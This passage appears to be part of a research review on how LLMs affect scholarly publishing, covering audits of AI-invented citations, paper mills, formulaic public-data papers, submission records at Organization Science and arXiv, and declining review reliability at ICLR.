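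Both audits found a steep rise, but their totals are far apart. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) puts the Topaz total at 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. That total covers more than three years, yet it is only half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The most likely reason is that Topaz's team left out references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes. An invented paper would have such an identifier only by mistake. The team also estimated how many of the references it flagged were really invented, but not how many invented ones it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum.

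### Who cites invented works and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues found that these totals came mainly from many papers with one or two invented references in an otherwise normal list, not from a few authors submitting papers full of them. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half the list unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. SSRN had a larger rise in heavily affected papers, at 2.0 points, but the share of lightly affected papers rose by 7.4 points.

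Even authors who know the literature can end up with invented references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary that *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. Its authors had the PubMed numbers of the works they wanted to cite and asked Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references. They didn't check the output, and most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Topaz told 林 that an AI tool had added an invented reference to a commentary while polishing it. Topaz checked the list but missed the invented reference, which the journal's editor then caught.

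Inexperienced authors are more likely to cite invented works. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Large teams had lower rates of invented references than small ones, perhaps because more people read the draft.

By 2025 these less experienced authors were publishing about as much as the others, and LLMs helped them catch up, Zhao and colleagues suggest. Some of the increase may be ordinary career growth, since the main comparison matched papers by date and field but not by how long their authors had been publishing.

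Many invented references name people who don't seem to exist. When names in the invented references of arXiv papers matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in genuine references from the same month and field. They were also slightly more likely to have male names. One false credit does little harm, but LLMs may also favour well-known authors when they suggest real works. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of this in the affected papers, whose genuine references also leaned towards prominent authors.

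### What moderators and journals catch

arXiv doesn't review papers, but its moderators turn away unsuitable ones. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. In August 2025, 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators don't systematically check references, so they were probably rejecting these papers for other weaknesses. They still let through 78.8% of the invented references that authors submitted.

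Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, and found that journals had left 85.3% of those references in place. This figure probably overstates how much journals miss, because the sample includes only published preprints and so leaves out any that editors rejected because of their references. Some of the unmatched references may also have been to real works that editors were right to keep.

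The most influential tenth of journals in PubMed Central had only somewhat fewer invented references than the rest, and the least influential tenth had more. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern. Some editors have also cited invented references. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial written partly by the editors of a higher-education journal, in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

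Journals seldom correct invented references after publishing them. At the time of the audit by Topaz's team, 98.4% of the affected papers had neither a correction nor a retraction, although many were recent and journals can take months to act. Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles. Some of the difference is due to reviews having longer reference lists. People who write clinical guidelines also rely more on reviews than on other articles.

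Invented works can also enter the databases that people use to check references. Google Scholar lists works that it has found only in other papers' references, so a work that doesn't exist can get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of such entries has grown steeply since 2024. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives the example of a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from a 2024 conference, that was never written but has a Google Scholar entry and several citations. An author who looks it up will find the entry and may copy it in good faith, so an invented reference doesn't prove that the author used AI.

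### Two audits with checks by hand

Sakai and colleagues audited 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology, in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference it couldn't match, and the team looked up those references by hand. They confirmed an invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

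Nine in ten of the papers the software flagged had no confirmed invented reference. Only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained an invented one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. A journal that rejected papers over one failed match would mostly be rejecting them because of typing errors and faulty text extraction.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) did a similar audit of computing education research. They flagged 464 suspicious references among the 113,588 in 5,225 papers published between 2021 and April 2026. After checking these by hand, they classed 30 references in 14 papers as invented. All 14 papers appeared in 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

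Most of the suspicious references in this audit also had innocent explanations. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. The most common explanation, in 229 cases, was that the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data was wrong, so software that relies on such data will attribute the publisher's mistakes to authors.

Only 13 of the 30 references cite works that don't exist. The other 17 combine a real paper's title with at least some invented authors, so Zhao and colleagues' title search would accept them. Zhao and colleagues believe such references are uncommon, and 30 references are too few to show whether they're right. But if the proportion were similar elsewhere, their estimate would miss more than half of the references that Denny and colleagues would call invented.

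Both hand-checked counts are minimums, because each team looked closely only at references to certain publishers or venues. The different methods also make it unsafe to rank fields. The upward trend isn't limited to computing. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the share of articles by scientists in the Netherlands that cite nonexistent publications has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT was released.

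### Why unsupported citations matter more

By citing a source, an author claims that it exists and that it supports what they wrote. Topaz and colleagues make this point at the start of their audit, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* quotes. All these audits check only whether the source exists, so they miss citations to real sources that don't support the text.

Citations of real papers that don't support the claim probably do more damage than invented references. A reader who looks up an invented reference finds nothing and has reason to distrust the claim, but one who finds a real paper, often on the right topic and by respected authors, may well not check whether it supports the claim. Others can then repeat the claim, citing a source that seems to back it.

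Citations that misdescribe a real source are also much harder to count, since someone has to read each source. The source may be behind a paywall, and experts may disagree about whether it supports a loosely worded sentence. Authors also misdescribed their sources long before LLMs, so there is no clean baseline. Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 study of papers on pass rates in programming courses, which found that authors did not always report the conclusions of cited work accurately.

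Zhao and colleagues say that unsupported citations are more common than invented ones, but they don't count the unsupported ones. Their data on invented references are an indirect clue, because an author who cites a paper that doesn't exist can't have read it, and may not have read the other references that the same LLM suggested. None of these audits tested this. A researcher could do so by mixing real references from papers that also contain invented ones with references from similar papers that don't, and asking experts whether each reference supports the claim it's cited for, without telling them which kind of paper it came from.

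### How paper mills work and how investigators find them

Paper mills serve researchers who need publications to graduate or win promotion. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mills usually work. A mill probably writes from templates, changing details such as the gene or the type of cancer. It makes up data or reuses images, sells authorship to people who may never have met, and may send the manuscript to several journals at once.

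*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, by Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), presents evidence that some journal editors cooperate with paper mills. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so the team could look for editors who had accepted suspiciously many papers that the journal later retracted or that readers criticised. They flagged 45 of its 18,329 editors. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted articles. More than half had also written retracted papers, and one group regularly handled each other's submissions.

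Brokers connect authors with such journals. One company in India, the Academic Research and Development Association, guarantees publication in journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When Scopus, a major journal index, dropped a group of them, the company replaced them with others. One of these journals, on HIV care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

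Investigators look for traces that mass production leaves behind:

- **Reused images.** Richardson and colleagues mapped 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers. Those that shared images tended to come from the same publisher at about the same time, as if a mill had placed them in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of them.
- **Odd wording.** Some papers replace standard scientific terms with clumsy synonyms, which investigators call tortured phrases.
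- **Impossible details.** A paper may name a gene but give a genetic sequence that doesn't match it, or describe a cell line that isn't what the authors say it is.
- **Template text.** Software can learn what the titles and abstracts of known mill papers have in common.

LLMs threaten the second and fourth of these methods most directly, because they can write each paper from scratch in fluent English. Image generators could similarly threaten the first.

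### How fast the mills have grown

Richardson and colleagues combined experts' lists of suspected mill papers, which gave a total of 32,786. The number published each year doubled every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase 16-fold in six years, and all papers by about a third. Retractions doubled only every 3.3 years. Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, estimates that journals will eventually retract about one in four mill papers.

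Some of this growth may come from increased detection. More people now search for mill papers, and they concentrate on fields where they have found them before. Richardson's team estimates that there may be 100 times as many mill papers as they have identified, according to The New York Times (2025). If that many are still unidentified, the count could change greatly depending on how hard people look.

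Scancar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by applying the same test to every year. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and 2,202 presumably genuine ones. They then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The flagged share was about 1% in the early 2000s and passed 15% in 2022. Even in the most cited tenth of journals, it exceeded 10% that year.

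A flagged paper's text resembles that of known mill papers, but this doesn't prove that a mill wrote it. The model caught 87% of the mill papers in both tests. It wrongly flagged 4.4% of the genuine papers in one test and 0.9% in the other. If the 4.4% error rate held for the whole cancer literature, about 7% of the papers would actually be from mills. If the 0.9% rate held, about 10% would be.

Both error rates may be different outside the tests, because the genuine papers tested came mostly from elite journals and from Nordic or Taiwanese institutions, and the model may make more mistakes on ordinary papers from elsewhere. This matters because the model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions. Scancar and colleagues point out that it wrongly flagged few genuine papers in testing and that most of the mill papers it missed were Chinese. But only about 5% of the genuine papers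 they trained it on came from mainland China, so they had little evidence on whether it flags papers for a Chinese style of scientific writing rather than for fraud.

### Formulaic papers from public health data

Some paper mills use real data instead of fabricating it. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years, and anyone can download the results. The latest round has more than 700 variables, and free software packages fetch and analyse them. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* notes that such respected data give a paper instant credibility. An author can test pairs of variables until one shows a statistically significant correlation, then write it up.

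In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 NHANES papers that each linked a single factor to a single health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024.

Such papers usually call a link significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who tests 100 factors unrelated to a disease should therefore expect about five "significant" results. Twenty-eight of the papers reported a link with depression, each as if it were the only one tested. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple tests to the whole set, only 13 links remained significant.

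The other 15 links could still be real, but the evidence for them is weak. The correction may be too lenient because it counts only published results. If researchers also ran many tests that found nothing and left them unpublished, fewer than 13 links might remain significant. Ten of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation also showed signs of selective analysis. They used only some of the available survey years, and a researcher can try different ranges of years until one gives a significant result.

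Some of the papers are near duplicates. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, by Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), identified 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and condition as at least one other paper. There were 3 in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024. Six of them, all published within a year, examined the same link between diet and lifestyle scores and kidney disease.

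Maupin and colleagues then tried making such papers themselves. They had LLMs reword published articles, changed the range of survey years and adjusted the numbers. Each paper took about two hours. They ran three through iThenticate, a widely used plagiarism checker, and none overlapped with any single source by more than 5%, the level at which editors usually become suspicious.

*Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describes similar floods of papers based on large health datasets other than NHANES. According to *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), the publisher Frontiers says that in one year it rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts as simple queries of public data, over 3,000 of which used NHANES. Frontiers had earlier accepted many such papers, and its journals published 29% of the duplicates that Maupin and colleagues found. The rejections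 show that editors can stop formulaic papers once they know what to look for, but someone still has to process all 12,000 manuscripts, and authors can submit the rejected ones to other publishers.

### How much of this AI caused

AI is very likely the main cause of the rise in invented references. In all four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, the rate was stable until late 2022 and then rose. On arXiv, fields that use LLMs more for writing tend to have more invented references (the correlation is 0.44), and so do individual papers that use LLMs more. LLMs are known to invent references when asked for them, and some authors have admitted that their invented references came from an LLM.

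The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz attributes the delay to publication time, since a biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days to get from submission to print. Publication time can't fully explain the delay, because preprints appear within days and show the same lag. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to rely on LLMs for references only when the tools gained web search and research-assistant features.

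Other causes probably add to the total. Topaz's audit couldn't distinguish careless use of AI from deliberate fraud by paper mills, and authors also copy bad entries from databases. But paper mills now have LLMs too, and many of the bad entries presumably began as LLM output.

The case is much weaker for paper mills, because they grew large before ChatGPT existed. In Richardson and colleagues' image-sharing network, 41% of the papers appeared in 2019 or 2020. The share of papers that Scancar and colleagues flagged had peaked by 2022, and almost everything published that year was written before ChatGPT came out in late November. Pressure to publish, paying customers and cooperative editors are enough to explain growth up to that point.

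The trend since then is unclear. The share of cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues' model flags fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. They suggest that publishers may be acting against mills, that PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers, or that mills may have switched to AI-written text that the model doesn't detect. If the last explanation is right, mills could be growing while the flagged share falls. Only 2.3% of the papers in the image-sharing network appeared in 2022 or later, but investigators may not have caught up, or mills may now be generating new images.

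The first jump in NHANES papers, from about four a year to 33 in 2022, came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Only 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a lead author in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Suchak and colleagues suggest that publishing incentives in China, or small organised groups, could be responsible, though they don't attribute any of the papers to mills.

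The jump in duplicates, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, fits LLM use better, since the total number of NHANES papers only doubled over the same period. Maupin and colleagues showed that LLMs can produce such papers cheaply, but not that anyone used LLMs to write these duplicates. Running an AI-text detector on the duplicates and on NHANES papers from before 2022 would help settle this.

### Whether invented references will fade

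Newer models invent fewer references, and checking whether a title exists takes little effort. 李 and 梅 cite a statement in which the *Science* journals say they already check references with software and have found no invented ones in the papers they have published. Authors also risk more now that arXiv has moved to ban those who submit invented references. All this should eventually reduce the number of invented references in published papers.

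The audits don't yet show a decline in invented references. Zhao and colleagues found no levelling off, even though LLMs with web search were common by then, and the rate Topaz measured was still rising in early 2026. But papers published in early 2026 mostly date from 2025, so neither audit is much evidence about the models that authors use now. If the rate is no lower in papers written in late 2026, better models alone won't solve the problem.

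A decline in invented references would also remove a useful warning sign, because an invented reference shows that nobody checked that part of the paper. Elisabeth Bik, a specialist in detecting scientific fraud whom 康 quotes, says that made-up references used to reveal AI-written papers, but that AI can now write papers with no visible errors. If a tool replaced each invented reference with a real one on the same topic, the paper would pass every audit described here, even if none of the new sources supported its claims.

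Better references would not make a pointless paper worth publishing either. Maupin and colleagues found three papers based on the NHANES health survey reporting that people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed. A more careful analysis of the same survey showed that the link disappears after allowing for diet quality and for whether people can afford enough food. The three simpler papers have been cited 30 times in total, and the more careful one twice. The three papers use real data and their calculations may well be correct, so software that checks titles, images or copied text would find nothing wrong. A reviewer would have had to ask about diet to see the problem.

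## Submission records from journals, conferences and arXiv

Unlike audits, submission records include the papers that editors and reviewers rejected. Few journals have published these records, and most of the evidence comes from one management journal, one machine-learning conference and preprint servers.

### Submissions to *Organization Science*

Gartenberg and colleagues, who include the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, analysed the 6,957 first submissions that the journal received from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran each abstract through the AI-text detector Pangram, treating a score below 15% as little or no AI writing and a score above 70% as mostly AI-generated. To check how well abstracts represented the full papers, they also scored 230 full manuscripts. Papers with high-scoring abstracts tended to score high in every section, but some with low-scoring abstracts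 had heavily AI-written text in later sections.

The 42% rise in submissions compares January 2024 to November 2025 with January 2022 to November 2023. The earlier period runs a year past ChatGPT's release, so any extra papers that LLMs produced in 2023 are in the baseline. That would make 42% an underestimate of the growth since ChatGPT. But submissions were already climbing before ChatGPT, so LLMs may not have caused all of the rise. For comparison, submissions rose by 20% during the COVID-19 pandemic.

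The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell after ChatGPT's release, so AI-assisted papers account for all the growth. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that the growth is primarily due to AI. That is probably right, but some AI-assisted papers would have been submitted anyway, by authors who used an LLM only to write up their work.

### How editors treated AI-written papers

Gartenberg and colleagues followed the papers submitted after ChatGPT's release through the journal's decisions. An invitation to revise is the usual step before acceptance.

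| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with light AI use did as well as those with almost none. Heavily AI-written papers did much worse, though the 3.2% invited to revise so far will probably rise a little. Of the 144 such papers that went to reviewers, 46 had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because they were recent and still under review. If editors keep inviting revisions at the same rate, about 4.7% of the heavily AI-written papers will get an invitation, compared with 12.7% of those scoring below 15%.

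These figures don't establish that using AI makes a paper worse. After controlling for readability, the date, the editor and where the authors work, papers with fully AI-written abstracts still had a desk-rejection rate about 19 percentage points higher than papers with fully human-written ones. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the difference was no longer statistically significant. People who write weak papers may use AI more. The same-author comparison may also be too imprecise to detect a modest effect, since it depends on people who submitted several papers and used AI to different degrees.

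Gartenberg and colleagues point out that the journal's workload is nearly the same whether the fault lies with the tool or with the people who use it. The distinction is very important, though, to an author deciding whether to use an LLM.

AI writing didn't help authors from non-English-speaking countries get past initial screening. The desk-rejection rate for teams based entirely in those countries was about 32 percentage points higher than for other teams, and the gap was about the same whether or not they used AI. Language may be only a small part of the reason, since these teams' topics and methods may also differ.

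Gartenberg and colleagues searched other journals for papers that had been rejected. They found 1.9% of the heavily AI-written ones and 0.8% of those with little or no AI writing. None of the heavily AI-written papers was in a top journal. The 1.9% represents only about eight papers, and many rejected papers were probably still under review elsewhere, so the difference could easily change.

### Schools that reward publication counts

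The University of Texas at Dallas ranks business schools by how much they publish in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. After the ranking began in 2005, some schools increased their output in those journals much more than others. Gartenberg and colleagues took these larger increases as a sign that the schools reward publication counts. They matched 48 such schools with 48 others that had published about as much before 2005.

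After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions per school grew by 0.10 papers more at schools that had responded to the ranking than at the others. Across 48 schools, that is about five papers a month, at a journal that received an average of 112. Such incentives may explain some of the growth in submissions, but the gap between the two groups accounts for only a small part of it.

More than half of the difference came from papers scoring between 15% and 30%, which editors treated as well as human-written ones. Heavily AI-written papers contributed only 0.014 a month, and that difference was no longer statistically significant when Gartenberg and colleagues left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. The comparison is some evidence that counting publications leads academics to submit more with AI's help, but little evidence that this counting produces the worst papers.

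### AI-written reviews and the extra editors

The journal's reviewers also use LLMs. Gartenberg and colleagues checked for AI writing in 10,389 reviews, the 79% that reviewers had entered as text instead of uploading as PDFs. By early 2026, more than 30% of reviews showed some AI writing. The team compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that those with more AI writing used more words about theory and fewer about data, and were much harder to read.

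Gartenberg and colleagues detected no effect of AI-written reviews on whether editors rejected a paper, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. They estimate that the rejection rate was 4.6 percentage points higher for papers with entirely AI-written reviews than for papers with entirely human ones, plus or minus about 13 points. They think editors are probably ignoring the AI-written reviews and relying on the other reviews or their own judgment. If so, a paper with three reviews, one of them AI-written, may in practice have had only two.

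To cope with the extra submissions, the journal increased its deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to eleven, and its active senior editors from about 30 to about 60. This kept the load on each editor steady or reduced it, although some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Bichler and Gopal assume in their model of collapse that reviewing capacity cannot grow during a flood of submissions, but here it did. However, the new editors are also volunteers, and every journal that recruits them draws on the same group of academics.

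### Whether LLMs make researchers more prolific

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured how much each researcher writes rather than submissions to a single journal, which could rise because authors have moved from other journals. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They left out the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort the results. They assumed that an author adopted LLMs in the month of the first abstract that their detector flagged, then compared the author's output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

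LLM adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The team also guessed from names and institutions who was likely to be a native English speaker. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. Authors with names that the team classed as Caucasian, at institutions in English-speaking countries, gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. One would expect this pattern if LLMs help most where writing in English takes the most effort.

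Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method can produce an apparent rise in output even if LLMs have no effect. Suppose an author writes one paper a month on average, with some random variation, and a detector flags 30% of papers at random. The month before the first flag can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to have fewer papers, with an expected output of 0.7. Months after the first flag have no such restriction, so they average 1. Output appears to rise by 43% even though the author's habits haven't changed.

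Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis on real arXiv data. They found a rise of about 43% using an LLM detector, and about 45% when they instead flagged any abstract containing a neutral word such as "data", "paper" or "find". When they applied the LLM detector to papers from before ChatGPT, they still found a rise of about 12%.

The original team replied with new estimates that avoid this problem. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes authors with flagged papers in 2023 and compares their output in the first half of 2022 with their output in the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17.3% or 25.1%, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. This comparison has no control group, so it includes any general rise in output over those two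 years. A second method, which compared adopters with a group that included future adopters, gave a rise of about 7%, which the team regards as a lower limit.

The original percentages are therefore probably too high, and 7% to 25% seems more plausible for the models of that time. Even this may not all be due to LLMs. Researchers who were about to have a productive year may have been more likely to adopt them, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation.

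The reply gives no new estimates for non-native English speakers. The bias that Renault and colleagues describe also grows as the detector flags more papers, so if non-native speakers use LLMs more heavily, they would appear to gain more even if the real effect were the same for everyone. They may well have benefited most, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

### Complex prose as a sign of quality

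Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex writing still indicates good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses the length of sentences and words, and counted a preprint as successful if it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to succeed if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely to succeed if they were LLM-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference followed the same pattern. The criticism by Renault and colleagues doesn't affect this result, because the result doesn't depend on when an author adopted LLMs.

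Editors usually can't tell which papers are LLM-assisted, so they see the two patterns mixed together. As more authors use LLMs, complex prose first becomes a weaker sign of quality and may eventually become a sign of poor quality. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would undo some of the benefit of LLMs to outsiders.

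Gartenberg and colleagues applied the same formula to abstracts at *Organization Science* but treated easy prose as a good sign. The abstracts became much harder to read between 2021 and 2026, and the journal was slightly more likely to desk-reject the less readable ones. Both teams found that LLM-assisted writing is harder to read, but they differ on whether difficult prose was a good sign before LLMs. The answer may depend on the field. The formula can't distinguish a precise technical term from needless jargon.

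### arXiv's monthly submissions

The preprint data in that dispute end in June 2024, and arXiv's monthly submissions have roughly doubled since then. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the server's own counts, which rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then reached 40,363 only two years later, in September 2026. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 submissions in October, even though arXiv had just limited how many papers each person could submit.

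The physicist Contaldi (2026) examined the sources of arXiv's recent growth using only submission counts and information such as author lists, so the results don't depend on an AI-text detector. From January 2022 to November 2025, the number of papers not listed under computer science grew by 8.1% a year, close to arXiv's long-run rate of 9%, while the number in computer science grew by 24% a year. Contaldi attributes the faster overall growth to the boom in AI research, though LLM-written papers within computer science may have added to it.

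The larger estimates of how much LLMs raised output are hard to reconcile with Contaldi's findings. If a third of researchers had adopted LLMs and each had then produced 36% more papers, total output would have risen by 12%. Contaldi found no sign of an increase like that outside computer science before late 2025.

From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were on average 17% above their earlier trend. In mathematics, they rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. The growth began two to four months after companies released models that could work for long periods with little supervision. It was generally larger in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk than in experimental fields.

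More people are also writing papers alone. In the first nine months of 2026, single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed-matter physics compared with the same months of 2025. Experimental particle physics, where large teams report measurements, showed no lasting shift towards single authors. Contaldi's explanation is that AI can now work through a research problem to the end, whereas earlier tools mainly helped with writing up the results. Some other change in theoretical fields could have produced the same pattern, but Contaldi doesn't know of one.

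Contaldi's own paper is an example. Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction. The work took about 3.75 hours, and Contaldi estimates it would have taken at least a working week by conventional means.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of volunteer moderators' time. He says this can delay other people's papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). September's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

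In mathematics, the number of people named on more than five papers in a month rose from 3 in September 2025 to 53 in September 2026. But about two thirds of the field's growth came from more people writing papers, not from the same people writing more. Dietterich could still be right about moderators' time if the most prolific authors submit the papers that need the most checking.

The counts don't show how many of the new papers are good. If AI can solve a problem with a correct proof, some of them are real contributions to mathematics, though they still add to the work of moderators and reviewers.

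### Five years of ratings at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviewers' ratings, so outsiders can study how well the reviewers tell papers apart. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) analysed the ratings from 2023 to 2027, using first-round ratings where possible. Reviewers give these before they read the authors' replies or discuss the paper with each other.

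Their model treats each reading of a paper as its quality plus a random error. Review noise, *v*, is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of quality across papers. The correlation between two readings of the same paper is then:

correlation = 1 / (1 + v)

The noise rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19. To see how this affects authors, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated, for each year, a conference that accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings. They define quality as whatever independent reviewers of a paper would agree on, so a prejudice that all reviewers share would count as quality.

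| ICLR | Reviewed papers | Correlation between two readings | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

The last two columns come from the simulation, since nobody knows which of the real papers were in the top tenth. Even in 2027 the process was much better than random selection, which would have rejected 68% of top-tenth papers.

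Ordinary disagreement between reviewers decided more cases at ICLR in 2025 than in 2023, because papers' ratings became more alike. ICLR used the same rating scale throughout this period. The variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among reviewers' ratings of the same paper fell only from 2.27 to 2.05. Ratings of 8, which meant a clear accept, fell from 12.0% of the total to 7.8%, and more papers ended up close to the threshold. Because reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less, the ratings up to 2025 don't support the explanation that overworked reviewers were making more mistakes.

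This may have happened because the extra submissions were mostly mediocre or because reviewers became reluctant to give high ratings. The share of low ratings hardly changed, which is some evidence against reviewers having become harsher overall. If the extra papers were mostly mediocre, acceptance became less informative even though reviewers were no more erratic. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, by contrast, acceptance becomes less informative because a heavier load makes reviews less accurate.

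### Why the 2027 result was so much worse

In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, more than in the three previous years combined. Submissions to ICLR more than doubled, but the conference also changed how it reviewed them. By 6 November 2026, papers had received an average of 3.1 reviews, down from about four the year before. ICLR had also replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one.

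Arbuzov and colleagues changed the noise, the number of reviews and the scale one at a time in the simulation. The increase in noise accounted for only 0.7 of the 5.4 points. Having fewer reviews accounted for 2.5 to 3.1 points and the coarser scale for 1.6 to 2.2, depending on which they changed first. These two changes also accounted for most of the rise in top-tenth rejections, from 17% to 25%.

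Fewer reviews and a coarser scale do so much damage because they create ties. With three ratings on a scale of 1 to 4, a paper's average can take only ten values. In the simulation, 21% of all papers had an average exactly at the cutoff, for example from two ratings of 2 and one of 3. The model picks among these tied papers at random. ICLR's area chairs, the senior researchers who make the decisions, also read the reviews and discussion, so the real loss may be smaller.

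Restoring the old number of reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance only from 58.5% to 60.8%. At three hours a review, it would take about 50 more working years of researchers' time.

These estimates also compare ratings from different stages of review. The 2023 to 2025 ratings date from the reviews' release, but the 2027 ratings come from early in the discussion, and some papers may have received more reviews later. Noise in the final ratings shows no clear trend from 2018 to 2025, so a study of final scores alone would have found no decline. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the agreement in final ratings is partly misleading. After the first round, reviewers with unusually low ratings often raise them. When the team simulated such changes without giving reviewers any new information about the papers, agreement rose but the choice of papers got worse. Real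 discussions can also correct mistakes, and the scores don't show how often that happens.

None of this tests whether AI was the cause. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that although easier writing with AI is a common explanation for the jump in submissions, their data don't show who used AI. They also couldn't separate human reviews from AI-written ones. The worst of the 2027 loss comes from decisions about the number of reviews and the rating scale, which the organisers could reverse. Arbuzov and colleagues believe the organisers made those decisions because of the jump in submissions, but this can't be confirmed from the ratings.

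### Which kinds of degradation the records support

Of the four meanings of "degrade", slower or more laborious checking has the strongest support. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years, assuming three hours a review. At *Organization Science*, extra editors handled the additional submissions, so the growth took more of volunteers' time but did not necessarily lengthen waits. AI is very probably a major cause of the growth in submissions at the journal and likely one at arXiv, but its part in ICLR's growth is unmeasured.

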